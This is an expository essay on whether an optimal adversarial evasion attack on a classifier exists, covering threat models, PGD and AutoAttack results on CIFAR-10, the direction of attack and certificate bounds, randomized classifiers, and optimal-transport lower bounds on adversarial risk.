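# Does an optimal adversarial attack exist? Defining and bounding the worst-case attacker against a classifier

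## Evasion attacks, threat models and what a bound means

An evasion attack is a change to an input, made after training has ended, that causes a classifier to give a wrong output. The classifier may be a spam filter, a malware detector or an image classifier. The US standards institute NIST (2025) traces the subject back to 1988 and to attacks on linear spam filters in 2004. In 2013 two groups independently found that gradient methods, which are used to train neural networks, can also find small input changes that fool them. Thousands of papers on attacks and defenses have followed. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) observed that the tests behind most proposed defenses were soon found to be wrong or incomplete. This is why there is interest in a best possible attack. If someone could define and run it, the result would establish how well a classifier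 withstands every attacker who works under the same rules.

The running example is an image classifier that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues trained for *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). It classifies pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as deer, horse and dog. A picture x is a list of 3,072 numbers, three colour values for each of 32 × 32 pixels, on a scale from 0 to 255 (or from 0 to 1 after rescaling). The classifier f gives each class a score and predicts the class with the highest score. Its clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test pictures for which the prediction matched the true label y, was 87.3%.

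A loss condenses the ten scores into one number that grows as the scores get worse for the true label. The usual choice, cross-entropy, converts the scores into probabilities and takes the negative logarithm of the true class's probability. Suppose a picture of a deer scores 4 for deer, 3 for horse and 1 for dog, with negligible contributions from the other seven classes. The probability of deer is then 0.71 and the loss is 0.35. Suppose someone then alters the pixels slightly and the scores become 3, 3.5 and 1. The probability of deer drops to 0.36, the loss rises to 1.02, and the prediction changes to horse. If the rules permit the alteration, the new picture is an adversarial example.

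### The threat model

Those rules make up the threat model, which specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge, permitted changes and resources. The goal may be any error (an untargeted attack) or an error into a chosen class (a targeted attack). Carlini and colleagues point out that in malware detection, the only error of interest is usually a malicious file that passes as harmless.

An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box, where the attacker has the whole model, to black-box, where the attacker can at most send inputs and read the outputs. According to NIST, the main reason to study white-box attacks is that they represent the worst case. A classifier that withstands every white-box attacker also withstands every black-box attacker under the same limits, but the reverse does not hold.

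For images, the permitted changes are normally all those below some size, the perturbation budget ε. The idea is that so small a change leaves the true label as it was. Four measures of size are common, here applied to a change δ = (3, −4, 0, 0) of a four-value input:

| Norm | What it measures | Value for δ |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | how many values change (a count, strictly speaking, and no true norm) | 2 |
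| ℓ1 | the sum of the sizes of all changes | 3 + 4 = 7 |
| ℓ2 | straight-line distance | √(9 + 16) = 5 |
| ℓ∞ | the largest single change | 4 |

The best attack under one norm may not be allowed under another. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko et al., 2020), a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, sets the CIFAR-10 budgets at 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2. Under the ℓ∞ budget, an attacker can change every colour value by up to 8 of its 255 steps. Changing all 3,072 values by that much gives an ℓ2 length of 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. Under the ℓ2 budget, an attacker can change a single value by half its range, which the ℓ∞ budget forbids. So neither set of allowed changes contains the other.

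The attacker's resources are the part of a threat model that researchers most often leave out. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, 2022) adds computing time to the size of the change, weighting time by how much it matters to the attacker. Carlini and colleagues are sceptical of tight limits on computation, because few realistic attackers could run 100 steps of gradient descent but not 1,000. They seem right for a worst-case guarantee, but the best *efficient* attack is undefined until someone specifies what counts as efficient.

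Real attackers may also ignore the budget. NIST describes a study in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, without using optimisation. Such edits can easily exceed a small norm budget, and a bound on the worst attack within that budget does not cover edits that exceed it.

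### Two attack problems and one curve

With the threat model fixed, an attack on one input becomes an optimisation problem, in one of two forms. The fixed-budget problem asks for the most harmful change of limited size:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ᵈ

Here L is the loss, p names the norm and d is the number of values in the input. The minimum-norm problem asks for the smallest change that causes an error:

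minimise ‖δ‖ₚ over δ, subject to x + δ getting a class other than y and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ᵈ

The size of that smallest change is the boundary distance of x, written d(x). It is zero if the classifier already gets x wrong.

In the fixed-budget form, the input with the highest loss may still be classified correctly. Suppose the picture shows a deer. If the classifier gives deer 0.40 and horse and dog 0.30 each, the cross-entropy is 0.92 and the prediction is correct, but if it gives deer 0.45 and horse 0.55, the cross-entropy is only 0.80 and the prediction is wrong. An attacker who maximized cross-entropy perfectly could therefore return a correctly classified picture even though an adversarial example existed. The margin loss, the highest wrong score minus the true class's score, avoids this because it is above zero only when the prediction is wrong. In the deer example, it goes from −1 to 0.5.

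Boundary distances also give the definition of robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the classifier gets right under every permitted change:

ρ(ε) = share of test inputs with d(x) > ε

If five pictures have ℓ∞ boundary distances of 0, 2, 5, 9 and 12 steps out of 255, clean accuracy is ρ(0) = 80% and robust accuracy at 8/255 is 40%. The robustness curve plots ρ against ε. A minimum-norm attack estimates the whole curve from one run per input, whereas a fixed-budget attack needs a new run for each budget or a binary search.

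A single point on the curve can mislead because the curves of two classifiers may cross. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the classifier that is more robust at 8/255 may then be less robust at larger budgets. In its experiments, moving the ℓ2 budget away from the RobustBench value shifted 17 CIFAR-10 defenses by at least five places in the ranking.

### Projected gradient descent and AutoAttack

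Neither problem has a closed-form solution for a neural network, so attackers search. The best-known search is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry and colleagues made the standard. Against the example classifier, with a budget of 8 steps out of 255, it runs as follows:

1. Shift every colour value by a random amount within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss, which tells for each of the 3,072 values whether raising it would raise or lower the loss.
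3. Move every value by 2 in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project back into the permitted set. A value that began at 100 must stay between 92 and 108, so a step from 107 to 109 ends at 108.
5. Repeat from step 2 a set number of times, and if time allows start again from another random point.

The update is x′ ← Π(x′ + α · sign ∇L), where α is the step size and Π is the projection. The older fast gradient sign method takes a single such step from the original picture, with α equal to the whole budget.

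The same classifier had an accuracy of 56.1% against that one-step method, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty steps, so the drop came only from the improved search.

Mądry and colleagues had reason to think that such a search comes close to the best available. They started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find much higher losses, though they granted that isolated higher maxima could exist. Later evidence supports the conjecture for changes to the step rule, but much less for changes to the loss. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. It starts with steps of twice the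 budget, halves them when progress stalls, and resumes from the best point so far. Over 43 classifiers, this lowered average robust accuracy under cross-entropy only from 54.84% to 54.00%. Changing the loss as well lowered the average to 48.53%.

Cross-entropy's weakness is its sensitivity to scale. Multiplying the deer picture's scores by 100, to 400, 300 and 100, leaves every prediction the same but pushes the probability of deer so near 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to practically nothing, and PGD has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein's remedy, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), divides the gap between the true class and its best rival by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, then negates the result. For the deer picture, the DLR is −(4 − 3)/(4 − 1) = −0.33 at either scale.

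Their ensemble, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in a fixed order, each only on the inputs that survived the ones before:

- APGD on cross-entropy, for 100 steps.
- APGD on a targeted form of DLR, aimed at each of nine wrong classes in turn.
- A targeted version of FAB, a minimum-norm attack that treats the boundary between two classes as locally flat and moves towards it.
- Square Attack, a black-box random search that uses up to 5,000 queries and no gradients.

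An input counts as broken if any of the four succeeds. Croce and Hein's results on three CIFAR-10 classifiers, at a budget of about 8/255, show why they wanted attacks of different kinds:

| Robust accuracy left by | Mądry and colleagues' classifier | Pang and colleagues' classifier | Xiao and colleagues' classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 44.75% | 89.48% | 39.99% |
| APGD, targeted DLR | 44.28% | 0.00% | 32.34% |
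| FAB, targeted | 44.75% | 0.00% | 79.28% |
| Square Attack | 53.10% | 35.82% | 20.44% |
| All four, best per input | 44.04% | 0.00% | 18.50% |

The cross-entropy attack alone would have made Pang and colleagues' classifier look excellent. On Xiao and colleagues' classifier, FAB found no adversarial examples, and the attack without gradients did best. Even on the example classifier, where the three white-box attacks give nearly the same result, combining all four attacks breaks 24 more of the 10,000 pictures than the best single attack. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defenses and did not claim it was the ultimate attack. It is still the usual test. *VanillaBench* (2026), for example, uses it to compare robust classifiers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

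### Which way each bound points

A successful attack proves that a permitted change to the picture can cause an error, because anyone can check that the altered picture lies within the budget and that the classifier gets it wrong. If an attack fails, such a change may still exist, since a better search might have found one. Ruling it out requires a certificate, which is a mathematical proof that no permitted change to that input causes an error.

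Write S(ε) for the success rate of the worst-case attacker, counting inputs that the classifier gets wrong anyway, so that ρ(ε) = 1 − S(ε). Let ρₐ(ε) be the accuracy that remains after some attack a, and c(ε) the share of inputs that are correct and carry a certificate. Then

c(ε) ≤ ρ(ε) ≤ ρₐ(ε), and equally 1 − ρₐ(ε) ≤ S(ε) ≤ 1 − c(ε)

Any attack gives an upper limit on robust accuracy and a lower limit on the worst-case attacker's success rate. Only a proof can give an upper limit on that success rate. For the example classifier, AutoAttack shows that the worst-case attacker succeeds on at least 55.96% of the test pictures. The true figure could be 56% or 90%, and no attack can rule out the higher value.

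When a classifier has both a certificate and an attack result, the gap between them can be small. Croce and Hein cite a classifier of handwritten digits with a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32%. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 93.96%, so only 64 images in 10,000 were neither proven robust nor successfully attacked. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports both numbers for each of its networks. RobustBench lists only accuracy under attack, because certified accuracy is often far below the true robust accuracy, especially for classifiers that were not trained for certification.

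The robust accuracy measured with an attack can also be far from the true value. Xiao and colleagues reported 52.4% for their classifier, and AutoAttack reduced this to 18.50%. Croce and colleagues then ran Square Attack from 30 random starts, instead of the one AutoAttack uses, which lowered it to 7.40%. All three figures are valid upper limits on the classifier's robust accuracy, but none guarantees a minimum.

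The wording in this literature makes that mistake easy. Sheatsley and colleagues write that their Pareto Ensemble Attack, which combines the best results from 576 attacks, "upper-bounds attack performance". As they acknowledge, this is relative to the attacks they considered, and an attack outside the set may do better. The terms used for distances are similarly confusing. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, take the smallest change that any of about a hundred attack implementations found for each picture and call it an empirical lower bound. It is a lower bound on the changes those implementations found, but an upper bound on the true distance to the decision boundary, because the smallest change that works can only be the same size or smaller.

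"Optimal attack" has four meanings. For a single input, it is either the smallest perturbation that causes an error or the most harmful one within the budget. In attack design, it can mean an efficient algorithm that no other algorithm would beat with the same computing time. In benchmarks, it tends to mean the best result from a pool of known attacks, which can improve whenever someone adds another attack. In theoretical work on data distributions, it concerns the error rate that an attacker can force no matter which classifier the defender chooses.

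## When a best attack on a given classifier exists

A best attack can exist even if nobody can find it. In the fixed-budget problem for one picture, the set of permitted changes is bounded, because no change may exceed ε, and closed, because a change of exactly ε is allowed. A neural network's scores and loss vary continuously with the pixels. By the extreme value theorem, a continuous function on a closed and bounded set has a maximum, so some permitted change raises the loss at least as much as every other.

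The argument is simpler for stored images because the attacker has only finitely many to choose from. An 8-bit image holds whole-number colour values, so under a budget of 8 steps each of the 3,072 values has at most 17 possible settings. That gives at most 17³⁰⁷² images, and one of them must be the best attack, whether or not the loss is continuous. The minimum-norm problem also has a solution, provided the classifier errs on at least one possible image, because one of the finitely many misclassified images must be the closest. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) defines input spaces where this argument works as those in which every input takes up the same number of bits and any two different inputs are at least some fixed distance apart. Most image encodings meet both conditions. The paper also proves that deciding whether a permitted change causes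 an error is NP-complete for a common type of network, but this result concerns how hard it is to find an attack, not whether a best one exists.

### A smallest change that no attack reaches

If inputs can vary continuously, the minimum-norm problem may have no solution. Suppose an input is a single real number, and the classifier predicts deer for x ≤ 1 and horse for x > 1. For a deer at x = 0, any increase greater than 1 causes an error, but an increase of exactly 1 does not. No successful change is the smallest, because halving its excess over 1 gives a smaller one that also works. The boundary distance is still 1, since successful changes can be arbitrarily close to 1. There is no minimum because the error region, all numbers above 1, is open, meaning that it does not include its own edge. A neural network's error region is also open if ties are resolved in favour of the true class.

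Counting a tie as an error removes the difficulty. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) adopt this convention in a footnote in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, so they can write the smallest change as a true minimum.

The choice of convention affects only one budget per input. For the deer at 0, budgets below 1 are too small and budgets above 1 are enough, whichever way the tie goes. At exactly 1, the deer counts as broken under the robustness condition d(x) > ε, although no permitted change breaks it. On a test set of 10,000 inputs, the robustness curve could therefore be wrong at no more than 10,000 isolated budgets.

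An optimal attack always exists when the attacker has a fixed budget and cares only whether the classifier makes an error. Any permitted change that causes an error is optimal, and if none does, all permitted changes are equally ineffective.

### The linear classifier

For a linear classifier, a formula gives the best attack. The classifier multiplies each input value by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and chooses between two classes by the sign of the total. Suppose the weights are w = (3, −4) and the total for some correctly classified input, called its margin, is 2. Changing the input by δ = (δ₁, δ₂) makes the total 2 + 3δ₁ − 4δ₂, so if ties count as errors, the attacker needs 3δ₁ − 4δ₂ ≤ −2.

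How far a budget of ε can lower the total depends on the norm. Under ℓ∞, the attacker can move both values by ε, the first down and the second up, and the total falls by 3ε + 4ε = 7ε. Under ℓ1, the two moves share one budget, so the attacker spends all of it on the value with the heavier weight and the total falls by 4ε. Under ℓ2, the best direction is straight against the weights, and the total falls by √(9 + 16) · ε = 5ε. The rates 7, 4 and 5 are themselves norms of the weights. Each is the dual of the norm that limits the change:

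‖w‖\* = the maximum of w · δ over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ 1

A change of size ε can lower a linear classifier's score by at most ε‖w‖\*, where ‖w‖\* is the dual norm of the weights w, so the distance to the boundary is the margin divided by ‖w‖\*. The ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms are dual to each other, and ℓ2 is its own dual. Fawzi and colleagues prove the ℓ2 case.

| Norm that limits the change | Dual norm of w | Boundary distance | Smallest change | Its size in ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ |
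|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 5 | 2/5 = 0.4 | (−0.24, 0.32) | 0.560, 0.400, 0.320 |
| ℓ∞ | 7 | 2/7 ≈ 0.286 | (−0.286, 0.286) | 0.571, 0.404, 0.286 |
| ℓ1 | 4 | 2/4 = 0.5 | (0, 0.5) | 0.500, 0.500, 0.500 |

The formula leaves out the limits of the pixel range. If the second value is already 0.7 on a scale that ends at 1, the attacker can raise it by only 0.3 and must lower the first value by 0.27 to make up the rest. The ℓ1 distance then grows from 0.5 to 0.57.

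Fawzi and colleagues also give an exact answer for a nonlinear classifier. Their smallest pictures have four pixels and show either a vertical or a horizontal line, with the vertical-line pictures slightly brighter. A linear classifier that adds up the brightness gets every picture right, but its ℓ2 boundary distance is only 0.1. A quadratic classifier, which factors as (x₁ − x₄)(x₂ − x₃), also gets every picture right. Each bracket equals 1 or −1 on these pictures, and the attacker has to bring one of them to zero. The smallest change that does this moves the bracket's two pixels 0.5 toward each other, and its ℓ2 size is √(0.25 + 0.25) ≈ 0.71.

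The same work shows how much the direction of a change matters. For the linear classifier on pictures with 2,500 pixels, random noise 15 times as long as the smallest adversarial change flips the label at most 1% of the time.

### Why an exact minimum-norm attack is at least as good as any other

For a fixed classifier and norm, let d(x) be the size of the smallest change to input x that causes an error. An exact minimum-norm attack a\* returns an error-causing change of size d(x) for every x that has one. If any other attack a succeeds on x within a budget ε, it has found an error-causing change no larger than ε. Then d(x) ≤ ε, so a\* also succeeds on x within that budget. Therefore, at every budget, a\* succeeds on every input that a does.

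The proof assumes nothing about how a works, so it holds whether a follows gradients, searches at random or combines other attacks, and however long a runs. The results of a\* trace the true robustness curve ρ, and the curve of every other attack lies on or above it.

The five pictures have boundary distances of 0, 2, 5, 9 and 12 steps. Suppose a heuristic attack finds changes of 0, 3, 5, 14 and 12 steps.

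| Accuracy left at a budget of | 2 steps | 8 steps | 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact minimum-norm attack | 60% | 40% | 20% |
| Heuristic attack | 80% | 40% | 40% |

At 8 steps, the heuristic looks perfect although it missed the smallest change on two of the five pictures.

If no smallest change exists, as for the deer at 0, an attack that always comes within some small tolerance of d(x) can replace a\*. Another attack can beat this replacement on an input only at budgets between d(x) and d(x) plus the tolerance.

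### Where the dominance fails

The argument relies on a single measure of perturbation size and a simple count of errors. It also assumes that the attacker has unlimited computation and full knowledge of the classifier. If any of these assumptions is relaxed, another attack can outperform the exact minimum-norm attack.

In the linear example, a different change is smallest under each norm, so an attacker who must return one change cannot be best under all of them. When a rule caps several norms at once, the exact attacks for the individual norms can all fail even though an adversarial example exists. Suppose the rule caps the ℓ1 size at 0.57 and the ℓ∞ size at 0.30. Every change in the table of the linear classifier exceeds one of the caps, but (−0.27, 0.30) meets both and lowers the total to −0.01. An exact attack on a combined measure would find this change, but each ratio between the caps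 requires a different measure. Rules that permit any change under at least one cap are easier, because the attacker can run the exact attack for each norm and keep whichever result fits.

Computing time is a property of the search rather than of the change it finds. Suppose an exact attack needs an hour to find a change of size 0.40 and a heuristic needs a second to find one of 0.41. Under Sheatsley and colleagues' weighting of time against distance, either attack could rank first, depending on the weight. If the attacker has only a minute, the exact attack may return nothing.

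A best attack can still exist when the attacker is penalized only for its changes to the inputs. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) studies an attacker penalized for either the share of inputs altered or the average ℓ2 length of the alterations. Under either penalty, the best attack alters exactly those correctly classified inputs that it can push over the boundary. It must stop at the boundary if the penalty is on length, but may go any distance beyond if the penalty is on the share of inputs altered. An exact ℓ2 attack that leaves all other inputs alone is therefore optimal under both penalties, as long as a tie counts as an error.

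An attacker who wants the classifier to be confidently wrong does worse by stopping at the boundary, where the wrong class barely wins and rounding or image compression may restore the right one. In the linear example with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the minimum-norm attack uses 0.4 and brings the total to 0, while an attack that uses the full budget brings it to −0.5. Both attacks move in the same direction in this example, but against a neural network the directions can differ. The nearest error may lie in a region where the wrong class never leads by much, while a slightly more distant error in another direction is far more confident. If we redefine an error as a total of −1 or less, for example, the minimum-norm attack for that threshold is dominant again, with a boundary distance of 3/5 = 0.6, but every threshold then has its own best attack.

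An attacker with limited knowledge may not know which boundary to aim for. Suppose the weights could be (3, −4) or (4, −3), with a margin of 2 in either case. The smallest ℓ2 change against the first pair, (−0.24, 0.32), leaves the second classifier's total at 0.08, so its prediction is still correct. The smallest change that fools both is (−0.286, 0.286), with an ℓ2 length of 0.404, compared with 0.400 for fooling either one alone. Pinot and colleagues conclude more generally, within their model, that an attack that works on all classifiers is never optimal against any one of them.

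### Randomized classifiers

A classifier that makes random choices can keep some information from an attacker who has read all its weights. Suppose it consists of two ordinary classifiers, f₁ and f₂, and flips a fair coin to choose which one answers after the attacker has submitted an input. Suppose also that some permitted changes to the input fool f₁ and others fool f₂, but none fools both. The attacker could always fool either classifier alone, but any one change fools the pair at most half the time. If some permitted change does fool both, the coin does not protect that input.

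Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, work through an example on a line. Half of the data sit at 0 and have the label −1. A quarter sit at −1 and a quarter at +1, all with the label +1. The attacker may move any point by at most 1. Classifier f₁ predicts +1 only to the left of −½, and f₂ predicts +1 only to the right of ½, so each misclassifies a quarter of the data without an attack. Against f₁ alone, the attacker moves the points at 0 to −1 and the points at −1 to 0. Since f₁ already misclassifies the points at +1, its error rate reaches 100%. The mirror image of this attack has the same effect on f₂. If a fair coin flip picks the classifier after the attack, the attacker can still move the outer points to 0, where both classifiers get them wrong. But moving the points at 0 left makes only f₁ misclassify them, and moving them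 right makes only f₂ do so. The error rate is therefore ½ + ½ · ½ = 75%.

A best attack on a randomized classifier still exists under mild conditions, but "best" now means that it maximizes the probability of an error. Meunier and colleagues prove this for bounded losses that take the higher value wherever they jump, a condition that counting ties as errors satisfies. At least one best attack always changes a given input in the same way, so an attacker who knows the classifier's probabilities gains nothing by randomizing too. However, the distance to the decision boundary becomes ambiguous. Suppose the classifier chooses between two classifiers with equal probability, and a change of size 1 fools one of them but fooling both takes a change of size 2. The smallest successful change then depends on whether the attacker accepts a success rate of one half.

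Randomness does help an attacker who must commit before the defender chooses. If the attacker always moves the points at 0 to the right, the defender can answer with f₁ alone and reduce the error rate to 50%. The attacker keeps it at 75% by choosing left or right at random.

The limit of one half applies to a single attempt. If the classifier flips a new coin for every attempt and the attacker can resubmit the same picture, the chance of at least one error is 75% after two attempts and above 99.9% after ten. A threat model for a randomized classifier must therefore include the number of attempts the attacker gets.

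Evidence that randomization helps trained networks is mixed. Pinot and colleagues built a mixture of classifiers for CIFAR-10 that kept 55% accuracy under a version of PGD adapted to it, compared with 42% for a single network trained on adversarial examples. Both figures are only upper limits on accuracy under the strongest attack. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023) report in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* that later work showed existing ways of building such ensembles were more vulnerable than their inventors had claimed. Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023) also describe the published findings as conflicting in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*. In addition, CIFAR-10 has ten classes, but most of the theory covers only two, as Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization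 in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*.

The mechanism is not in doubt, and it also appears outside evasion attacks. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) considers people who alter their own data to get a favourable decision. When an even mixture of two classifiers makes that decision, people who cannot satisfy both have to pick one, and the mixture misclassifies them with probability 0.5.

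### From one input to a distribution

The natural measure of the worst case over a whole data distribution is adversarial risk, the probability that a randomly drawn input has a permitted change that causes an error. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (Pydi and Jog, 2022) describes it geometrically. For deer pictures, it starts with the region where the classifier does not output "deer" and adds every point within ε of a point in it. An attacker can get any deer picture in this expanded region misclassified. Adversarial risk is the probability that a picture falls in the expanded region for its class, averaged over the classes.

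The definition has a technical gap. Probability theory for continuous data does not assign a probability to every set of points. It assigns probabilities to the Borel sets, which are those that can be built from simple sets such as boxes through a countable sequence of unions and complements. Expanding a region means placing a ball of radius ε around each of its points, usually uncountably many, and the result may not be a Borel set. Pydi and Jog prove that this can happen for every ε above zero. They start with a known example of a Borel set in a flat square whose projection onto a line is not Borel, and bend the square into half a cylinder of radius ε around that line. Each point on the line is then exactly ε away from the part of the cylinder directly around it and farther from the rest, so the expanded set meets the line in exactly the non-Borel projection.

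The example depends entirely on points at a distance of exactly ε, the same borderline cases that decide whether a smallest change exists. There are two ways to deal with them:

- The expansion of a Borel set always lies between two Borel sets that have equal probability, whatever the distribution. It can therefore take that probability as its own. Sets with this property are called universally measurable.
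- If the data have a probability density, the borderline points have total probability zero. It then makes no difference to the risk whether they count as broken.

This problem can't arise with 8-bit images, because every subset of a finite set has a probability. In theoretical work, however, Pydi and Jog report that neglecting it has led to incorrect proofs. Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2021), in *On the Existence of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)*, corrected an error about the measurability of expanded sets in their own published paper. *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification* (2022) extends the correction from error regions to losses by showing that if a loss is universally measurable, so is the worst loss within ε of each point.

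Choosing the best change separately for each of uncountably many inputs could produce a rule so irregular that its success rate is undefined. Pydi and Jog prove that if the error region is a Borel set, there is a best attack on the distribution: a measurable rule that moves every input by at most ε and achieves the full adversarial risk. Moving inputs at random within the same budget does no better against the same deterministic classifier.

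Even with such a rule, an evaluator can run it only on a sample. An exact attack on 10,000 test pictures would give the robust accuracy for those pictures without error. If the result were near 44%, the estimate for the distribution they came from would still have a 95% margin of error of about one percentage point either way.

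## Limits that hold for every classifier on a given distribution

An exact attack finds the worst case for one classifier, but the defender can always train another. Some of the damage may be beyond the reach of any training. To measure it, suppose that the defender knows the data distribution and may choose any classifier at all, and that the attacker then responds with the best attack on that classifier. The lowest adversarial risk the defender can achieve is the optimal adversarial risk:

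R\*(ε) = the lowest adversarial risk at budget ε over all classifiers

A classifier that achieves R\*(ε) is an adversarial Bayes classifier. At a budget of zero, this is the ordinary Bayes classifier, which predicts the more probable class for each input and errs only where the classes overlap. No classifier can lower the worst-case error rate under attack below R\*(ε).

### Pairing the pictures of two classes

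Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, derived R\* for two equally common classes. Optimal transport is the study of how to rearrange one distribution into another at the lowest average cost. In the textbook example, someone moves a heap of earth into holes of the same total volume. A transport plan assigns each shovelful to a hole, the cost is the distance it travels, and the optimal plan minimizes the average.

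Here the two distributions are the two classes, and the cost of pairing a deer picture with a horse picture is 0 if the attacker can turn both into the same picture and 1 otherwise. Under a norm budget of ε, the attacker can do this exactly when the pictures are at most 2ε apart, because each can move up to ε toward the other.

Suppose each picture is a single number and the budget is 1. Four deer sit at 1, 2, 3 and 6, and four horses at 5, 7, 9 and 10. Three possible pairs have zero cost: the deer at 3 with the horse at 5, the deer at 6 with the horse at 5, and the deer at 6 with the horse at 7. Each picture can be in only one pair. If the deer at 6 is paired with the horse at 5, no other zero-cost pair is left. The best plan pairs the deer at 3 with the horse at 5 and the deer at 6 with the horse at 7. The other two pairs each have a cost of 1, so the average cost is 0.5.

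Every free pair forces an error. If the attacker moves the deer at 3 and the horse at 5 to 4, the classifier gives both the same answer and gets one of them wrong. Two free pairs therefore mean at least two errors among eight pictures, or 25%. In general, let C(ε) be the lowest average cost. The share of free pairs is then 1 − C(ε), and each contributes at least one error for its two pictures, so

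R\*(ε) ≥ ½ (1 − C(ε))

Bhagoji and colleagues prove that the two sides are equal if the defender can choose any classifier. For a finite set of pictures, this follows from König and Egerváry's theorem that the largest number of free pairs with no picture in common equals the smallest number of pictures needed to include at least one from every free pair. In the example, each of the three free pairs includes the deer at 6 or the horse at 5. If the defender gives up on those two pictures, no remaining deer and horse can meet, so a classifier can protect all the others. The classifier that predicts deer up to 4 and horse above 4 does this, and its adversarial risk is exactly 25%.

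*Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings* (Pydi and Jog, 2019) gives a simpler proof for continuous distributions. It also shows that, for classes of bounded extent, R\* reaches 50% exactly when some transport plan has zero cost for every pair. If the defender can choose only among networks of one architecture, the formula still gives a lower bound on the risk, but the defender may not be able to reach it.

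### The pairing as an attack plan

In *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness*, Dohmatob (2020) interprets the best pairing as an optimal attack plan in which the attacker moves both members of each free pair to a common point. For a finite sample, a standard matching algorithm finds the plan. The attacker can compute it without seeing the classifier, and it forces an error rate of at least R\* on every classifier.

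Against a particular classifier, the plan may be far weaker than an exact attack. Suppose a classifier gets all eight pictures right at their exact positions but gives the wrong answer slightly to one side of each. An exact attack breaks all eight, but the plan breaks only two, one from each free pair, because it leaves the other four pictures where they are.

### Two Gaussian classes

Suppose a single feature is normally distributed with mean −2 for deer and 2 for horses. The variance is 1 for both classes, and they are equally common. Without an attack, the best classifier puts its threshold at 0 and misclassifies 2.3% of each class.

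With a budget of 0.5, the attacker can move every deer up by 0.5 and every horse down by 0.5. Each mean is then 1.5 from the midpoint, so no classifier can have an error below Q(1.5) = 6.7% on the shifted classes, where Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z. The defender can limit the error to 6.7% by keeping the threshold at 0, because only deer above −0.5 and horses below 0.5 can then end up misclassified, and they make up 6.7% of each class. The two bounds match, so R\*(0.5) = 6.7%.

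Pydi and Jog prove the general formula, R\*(ε) = Q((m − ε)/σ) for budgets below m and ½ for budgets of m or more, where m is the distance from each mean to the midpoint and σ is the standard deviation. The formula also holds for ℓ2 attacks in any number of dimensions if the features are independent and have equal variance.

| ℓ2 budget | Optimal adversarial risk | Risk with the threshold at 0 |
|---|---|---|
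| 0 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 0.5 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 1.5 | 30.9% | 30.9% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 50% | 84.1% |

At a budget of 2, the attacker can make the two classes identical. Above 2, the threshold does worse than a classifier that always answers "deer", so the best classifier changes abruptly at that budget.

A risk of 50% at a large budget may not mean the classifier is poor, because adversarial risk compares the prediction with the label of the original picture, even if the attacker has turned a picture of a deer into one of a horse. Pydi and Jog contrast this with a definition that uses the true label of the changed picture, under which a perfect labelling rule has no risk at any budget. R\* is therefore informative about classifiers only at budgets small enough to preserve the true label.

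### When a best classifier and a best attack both exist

The ordinary Bayes classifier can label each input separately. Under attack, the prediction at one point affects every input within ε of it, so the defender has to choose the whole region for each class at once. Awasthi and colleagues prove that a best classifier exists if a norm limits the change and at least one of the two classes has a probability density. Their original 2021 theorem lacked the density condition. The condition is not necessary, since the matching theorem shows that a finite dataset, which has no density, still has a best classifier.

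They also prove that the defender can choose a best region for deer that has no thin strips, meaning that every point of the region lies in a ball of radius ε contained in the region. A strip too thin to contain such a ball protects no deer, because the attacker can push each one out, but it lets the attacker push horses in so that they are misclassified as deer.

The best classifier need not be unique. *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) notes that if two regions are best, so are their union and their intersection. Regions in between may be worse. In the Gaussian example with a budget of 3, predicting deer everywhere and predicting deer nowhere both give 50% error under attack, but predicting deer below 0 gives 84.1%. According to *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024), the best classifier for two such Gaussian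 classes is essentially unique only at budgets below half the distance between the means. For some other distributions it is not unique at any positive budget, even though the ordinary Bayes classifier is unique.

A best attack plan exists if every limit of zero-cost pairs is also a zero-cost pair. This condition holds when the attacker is allowed a change of exactly ε. Dohmatob proves the corresponding property of the cost. The plan may have to be random, because a picture's probability can be split among several partners.

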